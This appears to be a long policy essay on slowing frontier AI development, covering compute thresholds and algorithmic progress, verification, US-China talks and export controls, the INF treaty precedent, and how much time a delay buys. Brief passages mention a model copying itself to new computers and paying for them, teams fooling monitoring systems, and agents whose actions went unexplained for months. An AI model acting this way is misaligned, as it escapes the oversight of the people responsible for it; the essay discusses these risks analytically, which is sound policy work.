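Barnett's institute favours a halt, and the ratings are his own judgement. Some are open to dispute, such as his view that governments could easily reverse the growing influence of AI companies. But the pattern is convincing. The developments he considers almost impossible to reverse mostly involve information, such as a better method or a model's weights, which people can't unlearn or take back. Most of those he considers reversible are political decisions.

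Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance. On its own, that argument is too broad, since it would have been just as valid in 2020. It is more persuasive for the steps he wants now, which are much less burdensome than a halt. He asks governments to locate existing chips, require location tracking in new ones, encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them, and make developers report on their most capable models.

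### How a fixed limit wears out

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a hundredfold fall takes

log 100 ÷ log *r* years.

If the computation needed for a given capability fell a hundredfold, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴, the treaty's limit. Another hundredfold fall would reduce it to 10²² FLOP, an amount that the treaty would let anyone use without asking and that 16 H100s could perform in about a week.

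| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The limit would keep newly trained models below today's frontier for two to four years at the middle rates and for about 13 months at the highest rate.

The cost of training falls even faster because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that makes a given capability a hundred times cheaper in about three years and five months. The treaty would try to slow both trends by restricting research.

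The table also assumes that developers start from scratch. They could instead apply better methods to their existing models, using up to 10²³ FLOP, and pass today's frontier much sooner. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The best-known estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three sources that put the factor at roughly three or four, one of them a guess by Amodei. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60, while Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives only 1.6.

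These figures measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025, includes the training that follows pretraining, and measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability. Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out improvements in the data. This omission could be large, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of the gain.

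Clever algorithms and better data both let a developer do more within the limit, so the broader estimates are more relevant to a threshold than Gundlach's 1.6. But they are also easier to inflate. Newer models may have trained on questions similar to those in the tests, and some use much more compute on each answer, which is not included in training compute. Developers who are catching up may also learn from the outputs of stronger models, and under a halt there would be no new stronger models to learn from.

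The data are also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that capability for a given amount of training compute improves by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, with a median of 0.4. It warns that a careless reading of the data could extrapolate a fivefold gain in a single month to an improvement of 5¹² times a year, or about 240 million. Epoch AI says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

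Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested cut compute needs by less than a factor of 10, and they estimated from other research that the rest contributed less than another factor of 10. This explains a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales.

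Most of the remaining gain appears to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better methods have helped small developers much less than large ones. Some of the apparent progress over time would also come from growing compute, so a cap on compute would slow it. Both findings would help compute governance, but they rely on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the study had 29 million weights, and the trends were fitted to runs starting at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the treaty's limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP isn't small in the study's sense, so the larger gains may well apply to it.

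With estimates this far apart, nobody can say whether a threshold set today would last one year or ten. Legislators would have to set it lower than seems necessary and give somebody the power to change it quickly.

### Once a dangerous model exists

Training limits work only if developers stop before they create a dangerous model. Running a model takes so few chips that, once one exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres, and work out what people were using them for.

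Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem. Training leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Even a government that destroyed every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

If the weights became public, stopping people from running the model could be effectively impossible, and a model that could copy itself to new computers and pay for them might not need people to run it. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme countermeasures, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, but even those might fail.

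How soon this applies depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett includes any model that can substantially help to build a directly harmful one, and any model that someone could modify to do so. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, which makes it harder to assume that existing models, or at least the company's unreleased ones, fall outside this definition. Those models work alongside thousands of human employees, so they may not meet it. But if they came close, a treaty that didn't restrict inference would also allow AI research to continue.

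### Training across many small sites

If developers could train frontier models equally well across hundreds of small clusters connected by ordinary internet links, they could carry out a forbidden training run while keeping each cluster below the size that inspectors monitor. Frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing research on this kind of distributed training, partly because it would let them use chips wherever there is power.

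Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure has drawbacks, and a capable state might get round some of them. A scattered training project would still need a lot of chips, money and skilled people, any of which could expose it. Scattering would therefore make looking for large sites a less reliable way to find large training runs, but the runs could still be detected.

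### Lower limits and partial delays

Supporters of compute limits can answer that a threshold doesn't have to stay fixed. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, but keeping it lower after that would require the executive council's agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model used.

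This would work for a while, but as dangerous training came to need less compute, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters too. If 16 chips were the largest safe cluster at the start and the compute needed fell threefold a year, that limit would shrink to one chip in about two and a half years. At tenfold a year, it would take 14 months. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that enforcement would become more and more intrusive is therefore fair if compute is limited but research is not.

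Another reply is that the best models will still need the largest clusters. Better methods help everyone, including the companies with the most chips, which keep adding more. This is a good argument if new dangers appear first at the frontier. A government that controls the large sites can then delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability and give defenders time to prepare, but it can't keep everyone else from getting it eventually, which is Toner's objection to fixed-capability targets.

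Whether a temporary delay is enough depends on the goal. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and compute limits could provide that at all but the fastest rates in the table, unless developers got most of their progress from improving existing models. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so they also need the research restrictions to work. Evidence that thresholds become ineffective in a few years is a serious problem for their plan but a minor one for Amodei's.

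### What to measure

Governments could find out whether they are losing the option of restraint by tracking a few quantities:

- The number of AI chips that nobody can locate. Manufacturers' sales records, minus the chips in known data centres, would give a first estimate.
- The least compute that any developer has used to reach a fixed level of capability. Testers would need unpublished questions, and would have to count the compute spent on answering as well as training.
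- How much efficiency developers lose by spreading a training run across distant sites, and the largest run that anyone has completed this way.
- The smallest cluster that can run the most capable model.
- How much AI speeds up AI research, from assessments like METR's but with fewer redactions.
- How often skilled teams can fool the monitoring systems in authorised tests.

The second measurement would do the most to settle the argument about thresholds. If a developer matched GPT-6 Astra in 2028 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit would allow anyone with approval to train a model that capable. OpenAI considered Astra's full cyber abilities too dangerous for general release. Governments could agree now on how they would respond, for instance by lowering the limit tenfold, instead of starting negotiations after the result came in.

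## Whether rival states would slow together

Inspections of data centres would work only if both the United States and China accepted them. Many people in Washington think this requirement rules out a slowdown. They argue that if the United States slows, China won't, and America will give up its lead.

People who say this may mean one of three things:

- China would race whatever the United States did. If so, no agreement is possible.
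- China would slow down if it were sure the United States would too. An agreement then depends on whether each country can see what the other is doing.
- China would sign an agreement and cheat. What matters then is how much it could gain before anyone noticed.

A Chinese official could believe any of these about the United States.

### What the two presidents have said

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. On 26 September, the day after he hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also called the technology "almost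 completely good" but said "we have to watch it".

Xi sounded more cooperative in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". But a government could agree with this and still develop AI as fast as possible.

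The claim that China won't slow down alongside the United States is an untested prediction, because Washington has not offered to slow down if China does the same.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it in September during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

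Each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts are otherwise nearly the same. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in or by November, and set up the incident channel, but they don't promise to limit the speed of development. The deal was part of a wider trade package, which according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) included a pledge to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a Chinese promise to buy American coal.

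US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to the question of pace, because required tests may delay a release.

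The US-China incident channel is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Even then, warnings could come late, since OpenAI took about two months to understand what its own agents were doing.

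Bessent said after Shenzhen that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the summit includes this, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions human control of AI in general but no military limits. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of operation, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

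Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He says cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA).

### Export controls as a test of containment

While the two governments talk about AI safety, the United States is also trying to slow China's AI development by restricting its access to chips. These controls are the best current test of whether one state can contain another's AI. The rules have changed direction several times:

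| Date | What the United States did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocked sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100 | Nvidia made Chinese versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Blocked those versions too | Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales | Nvidia lobbied to have them restored |
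| Summer 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, for a 15% share of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the H200, for a 25% share | Few Chinese orders by November 2026, according to Bessent |
| November 2026 | Tightened access through data centres in other countries | China threatened countermeasures |

The H200 does more than six times as many calculations a second as the H20, so by the end of 2025 the controls on direct sales had become much looser. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

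The latest rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. That week Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A day after the meeting he called exports of advanced chips "destructive" and said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

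Profit explains part of this wavering. Nvidia wants the Chinese market, and the government has asked for a share of the sales. So even a government determined to contain a rival has its own incentives to let some chips through.

Other chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that people know little about the trade.

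The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, supports tighter controls. It had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

On these figures, if the new US measures closed both routes completely and China could replace none of the chips, China would lose roughly 40% of its advanced compute. Making up the loss would take a little over four months if compute grew fourfold a year, or nearly seven months if it grew 2.5-fold. Real enforcement will be less complete, so this delay would probably be shorter.

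The effect of the controls as a whole is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. The evidence from DeepSeek, whose success is often cited to show that the controls failed, is mixed. The company trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version made for China that was legal to sell there until October 2023. V3 showed that good engineers can do a lot with slightly worse chips, but it didn't show that they can do without good ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers but clearly haven't stopped them.

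### Whether controls make China less willing to agree

A policy could delay China by months but also make a joint slowdown less likely. Chinese leaders might reasonably see a proposal to limit AI as one more attempt to keep their country behind, especially if the United States kept its export controls, as Amodei wants.

The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind", though he has a political interest in saying so. If they catch up, the United States will lose its control over the supply of chips, and inspectors will have another set of factories to monitor.

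On the other hand, a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to a mutual slowdown, and the United States could offer access to chips in return. In a 2025 deal with China, it delayed an export rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until November 2026 and suspended some tariffs, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. So far it has used such concessions to get better trade terms, not limits on AI.

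China's response to the November rule somewhat supports this more hopeful view. Its commerce ministry protested that the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders. But Xi went ahead with the summit and called for cooperation on AI safety, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these minerals for chips and military equipment, so letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate.

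Pressure doesn't necessarily make China more willing to limit its AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and that friendship with Trump is Xi's best option for doing so (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Xi also wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027. These are good reasons to keep talking, but they would apply even if China had no intention of slowing down.

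### Inspectors at the missile factory

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each check the other's compliance by inspecting its missile sites. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the inspections as a precedent for AI.

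The inspections worked in stages:

1. Each country declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were.
2. Inspectors visited the declared sites to check the numbers, then watched the missiles' destruction.
3. For 13 years, each country could make surprise visits to the other's declared sites, up to 20 a year at first.
4. Each could also station inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna in Utah.

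Votkinsk was a hard case because it still produced a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, part of which closely resembled a banned one. Inspectors could measure the containers leaving the plant and X-ray their contents.

The negotiations took six years, and the Soviet side walked out for more than a year after the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe. Soviet leaders had long treated inspections as an excuse for spying. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them, partly because he wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations. The United States then backed away from its demand for anytime, anywhere inspections, because the Soviets would have gained the same access to secret American sites. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

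An AI agreement would have similar political requirements. Both leaders would have to want it enough to overrule officials who fear spies. American companies would have to give Chinese inspectors, or some neutral body, access to their most valuable property. Congress would have to give the government a power over training that it doesn't yet have. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement would be simpler, but the next president could end it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has only two years left in office.

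Supporters of an AI treaty can take some encouragement from the missile talks. A government that had refused inspections for decades changed its mind within a few years, and the talks survived a new deployment of weapons. There is also a precedent for foreign inspectors at a private company, since the plant inspected in Magna belonged to Hercules, an American contractor.

### Where the comparison fails

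Limits on AI models would be harder to verify than limits on missiles because software can be copied. Inspectors could count missiles and watch them being cut up or blown up, but no government can prove that it has deleted the last copy of a model. Inspectors could count chips instead, but they would also have to know what the chips were being used for.

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one after the deadline would have proved a violation. Pacing would be harder to check than a halt because inspectors would have to judge whether a model was too capable or had come too soon, which leaves much more room for dispute.

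The most serious difference is how much a country could gain by cheating. The treaty covered less than 5% of the two countries' nuclear warheads. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 missiles, the United States could still have retaliated with thousands of weapons. A secret AI project might produce a system that changes the balance of power before anyone discovers it. AI inspectors would therefore have to be better than those at Votkinsk, even though their job would be harder.

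The treaty also shows how such an agreement can fail. Inspections stopped in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, then withdrew in 2019. American officials had also complained that China, which was never a party, was free to build such missiles. An AI agreement between two countries would come under similar strain if companies in other countries caught up.

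### How badly China wants to race

Some observers doubt that the Chinese government wants to race as much as Americans assume. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on getting people and businesses to use AI, and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Public chatbots already have to pass a security assessment. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China can challenge it, and it has no obvious reason to let an AI system do so. On this view, it might accept limits on AI because they would strengthen its control.

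The lack of orders for the H200 also fits this view. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within two years would presumably let its companies buy every good chip they could. But China may not trust an American supplier, given how often the rules have changed, and may be preparing for a longer race with its own chips. Its companies can also rent better chips abroad, at least for now.

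The party's wish for control doesn't mean it wants to go slowly, since it could restrict what the public sees while its researchers work as fast as they can on systems for the state. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The accusation comes from a rival government, but if it is accurate, it shows that people in China badly want to catch up. Followers who rely on copying might also slow down if the leaders did.

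### If one side cheats

Some people would oppose an agreement even if China seemed sincere, because they think secret violations would be decisive. Their case depends largely on recursive self-improvement. If it could turn a few months of hidden work into a permanent advantage, discovering the violation afterwards would be little use. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can hide a violation. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that even Amodei, who wants governments to attempt global coordination, considers the stronger forms of it unlikely.

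This is a strong objection to relying on promises. It is weaker against an agreement with inspections, because inspectors only have to catch a violation before it matters. Suppose the United States were eight months ahead and slowed to half speed while China secretly continued at full speed. Each month of cheating would shrink the American lead by half a month, so China would need 16 months to catch up. A project large enough to do that would need many chips and people, and American intelligence agencies would have more than a year to find it. They would have much less time if China's progress accelerated sharply or the United States stopped completely.

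The same calculation looks worse for China, which has no lead to protect it. If the United States cheats, the gap starts to widen immediately. Chinese officials have heard American companies call for a slower pace while Anthropic's own development doubled in speed. They may suspect that pacing is a trick, much as Soviet biologists assumed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was one. China would have little reason to join an agreement that let inspectors into its data centres but relied on the word of American companies.

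### What would settle it

Washington could test its argument that China will never slow down by making a conditional offer. For instance, it could promise to make American companies wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, for as long as China enforced the same rule and both sides admitted inspectors. If China refused repeatedly, even when the terms protected its commercial secrets and didn't freeze it in second place, that would be good evidence that it intends to race regardless. If it accepted the limit but rejected inspectors, Americans would have reason to suspect cheating. If it accepted both, Washington's argument would be hard to maintain.

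China could act without waiting for an offer. It could invite American inspectors to one large data centre in return for a visit to an American one, which would show whether either country can tolerate this kind of access. It could also limit how its own companies use AI to build AI, and use the new channel to report an embarrassing incident of its own before outsiders found out. If Washington refused to allow the return visit, that would suggest the obstacle was at least partly American. Finding a large hidden training centre in either country, after both had promised to declare them, would be the strongest evidence for those who think an agreement would fail.

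Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At that meeting, either could propose a first exchange of visits, though they may be more concerned with their trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

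## How much time a slowdown could gain

Any company can delay a training run by six weeks, but every state able to build frontier AI would have to agree to a ten-year halt. Between these extremes, the time gained depends on who slows down and how far ahead they are.

Suppose the leading developer is *L* months ahead of the next one, which continues at full speed, and the leader delays its own work by *d* months in total. The frontier moves back by *d* or *L*, whichever is smaller, because after *L* months the competitor gets there instead. So if the leader wants to stay ahead:

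- One company can delay the frontier by at most its lead over the next company, and a company in second place can't delay it at all.
- All the companies in one country can delay it by at most their lead over the best foreign developer.
- If every capable state slows down, no competitor sets a limit, and the gain depends on how long the agreement lasts.

Anthropic's six-week delay may therefore not slow progress at the frontier. If OpenAI would have reached the next level of capability first anyway, it still does so on the same day. The delay does postpone any danger that Anthropic's own model would have added.

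### How far apart the competitors are

The leading American companies are very close together. In spring 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's best model 159.4 points on its Capabilities Index, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Google was a little over two months behind OpenAI, Anthropic nearly three and Meta between three and four. The uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide, so even the order isn't certain. The index can also miss models that a company holds back, as Anthropic was doing with Mythos at the time.

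Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones can seem contradictory because a gap in test scores doesn't show the gap in time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the two countries' best models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). When the best models get nearly everything right on a test, a model that is many months behind can score almost as well.

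The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried to avoid this problem. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on. It treated models like students in an exam and estimated each model's ability, *θ*, and each task's difficulty, *δ*, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using

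chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

Hard tasks therefore measure a strong model's ability better than easy ones that every model solves. On one set of maths problems, DeepSeek scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of translating software into other programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Overall, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high as DeepSeek's. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report suggested two months. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

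Other estimates in months are similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current gap at six to seven months. The gap may grow to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

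Some of the remaining spread comes from how people measure the lag. Suppose American developers release a model that scores 150 in January and one that scores 158 in September, and a Chinese model scores 154 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind if we match it to the weaker American model, three months behind if we match it to the stronger one, and seven months behind if we draw a straight line between the two American scores. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth trends for this reason.

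The lead over open-weight models matters more for misuse, because anyone can run them. Epoch AI reports that they were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. This count is generous to open models, because it treats one as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. Open models trail by eight points on average, which would take almost seven months to gain at the frontier's usual rate of growth. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so the true gap may be larger.

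### What a delay does to capability

If time horizons double every *T* months, a developer that delays by *d* months has a horizon 2^(−*d*/*T*) times as long as it would have had on the same date without the delay. The table uses the recent doubling time of about four months and the older one of seven.

| Delay | Doublings missed (four-month rate) | Horizon shorter by (four-month rate) | Horizon shorter by (seven-month rate) |
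|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.1 | 8% | 4% |
| 6 weeks | 0.3 | 21% | 13% |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 41% | 26% |
| 7 months | 1.75 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 year | 3 | 88% | 70% |
| 2 years | 6 | 98% | 91% |

A six-week delay leaves a developer with a model whose horizon is between 12 and 13 hours, when it would otherwise have been 16. Few people would think that difference makes a dangerous model safe, so a delay this short is useful mainly for finishing specific tasks, such as securing the weights.

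The year or two that Amodei hopes for would make a much bigger difference, but it is longer than any American company's lead over its rivals and probably longer than the United States' lead over China. With a seven-month lead over China, American companies could gain just over half a year without losing first place. Gaining a full year or more would require China to slow down too, or at least to benefit less from American progress.

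### Whether a slowdown would use up the whole lead

The second possibility is more realistic than it may sound, because Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. They train on American models' outputs, buy similar training data and skip methods that others have already found useless. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow and would probably slow down too.

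ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. Restricting compute or the use of AI in AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public might not shrink it at all. If following American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies keep each model private for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about as much as the American companies do. But holding back releases doesn't slow development inside the companies, so it wouldn't help prevent an accident like July's. Neither policy would take back what Chinese developers have already learned, so the extra room to slow down would appear gradually. Nobody has tested how quickly Chinese developers would start making their own discoveries.

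The effect of a compute restriction is easier to calculate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that growth in compute and better training methods together had the same effect as multiplying training compute more than tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, a company that halved its compute would lose log 2 ÷ log 10 of a year, or about 3.6 months, and one that gave up 90% would lose a year. The loss would be greater in practice, because researchers also need compute to discover better methods. These short delays are reassuring for anyone worried about China, but they also mean that even a drastic cut in compute gains only a modest amount of time.

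Amodei writes that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, but American officials may never think that lead is long enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China influences them more than any measurement of the lead. No lead will be long enough if people point to China's engineers whenever benchmarks favor the United States, and to its power stations whenever those engineers take better-paid jobs in America.

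Qian's explanation is plausible, but it is also reasonable to want a margin for error when estimates of the lead range from four to 14 months. A government that meant to use its lead to slow down could say in advance how much of it to give up. For example, it could slow down until two independent measures show China no more than four months behind, and then reconsider. Speeding up recursive self-improvement to widen the lead first would defeat the purpose, because that is the process that most needs slowing.

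### Slowdowns that nobody agreed to

Shortages already slow AI development somewhat. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Memory chips became scarce at about the same time because AI data centres were buying so many, and Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, expected the shortage to last beyond 2026.

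Local opposition adds to the delays. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, found that local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year in August 2025, and in early 2026 legislators in at least six states, including New York, Georgia and Virginia, proposed temporary bans. The federal permitting law that Trump signed in December, by contrast, favours faster construction.

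Nobody can say precisely how much time all this gains. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that shortages cut the yearly growth in training compute from fourfold to 2.5-fold. The next fourfold increase would then take 18 months instead of 12. The effect on frontier models could be smaller, because a company short of chips can prioritize training runs over serving customers.

Local bans are legal constraints, so they are closer than shortages to Suleyman's idea of containment. But they contain AI only by accident, since residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, noise and heavy water use. A company that gives up on one county can also build in another. Shortages are an even weaker safeguard, because high prices fund the new factories and power stations that end them. Neither lets anyone slow a careless AI developer more than a careful one, or lift the limit once safety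 research has caught up.

Shortages also affect countries differently. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this matters little for now because China lacks the advanced chips and memory to use it. If China obtained enough of both while American companies were still waiting for power, the American power shortage would shrink the United States' lead.

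### What the time is worth

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk depends on what researchers could do with that time. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong, but he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much. His figure of a year or two is a judgement about research that hasn't happened yet, so he can't derive it from measurements.

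His view of 2023 is right about alignment research but less convincing about everything else. A six-month pause that year would have delayed every later model by six months, if developers hadn't made up the time. Alignment researchers would have had no more time to study strong models before even stronger ones arrived. But legislators, hospitals and security agencies, which need calendar time to prepare, would have had six more months. A delay now helps both groups, which is a good reason to think it is worth more than one in 2023.

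*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that calendar time matters even if AI speeds up research of every kind, because people still need time to think and argue, and many institutions have fixed schedules. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Slowing AI is one way to give officials more time for such decisions. The Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions that the time could also be used to improve security around biological laboratories.

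### What it costs

Delay also postpones the benefits of better AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

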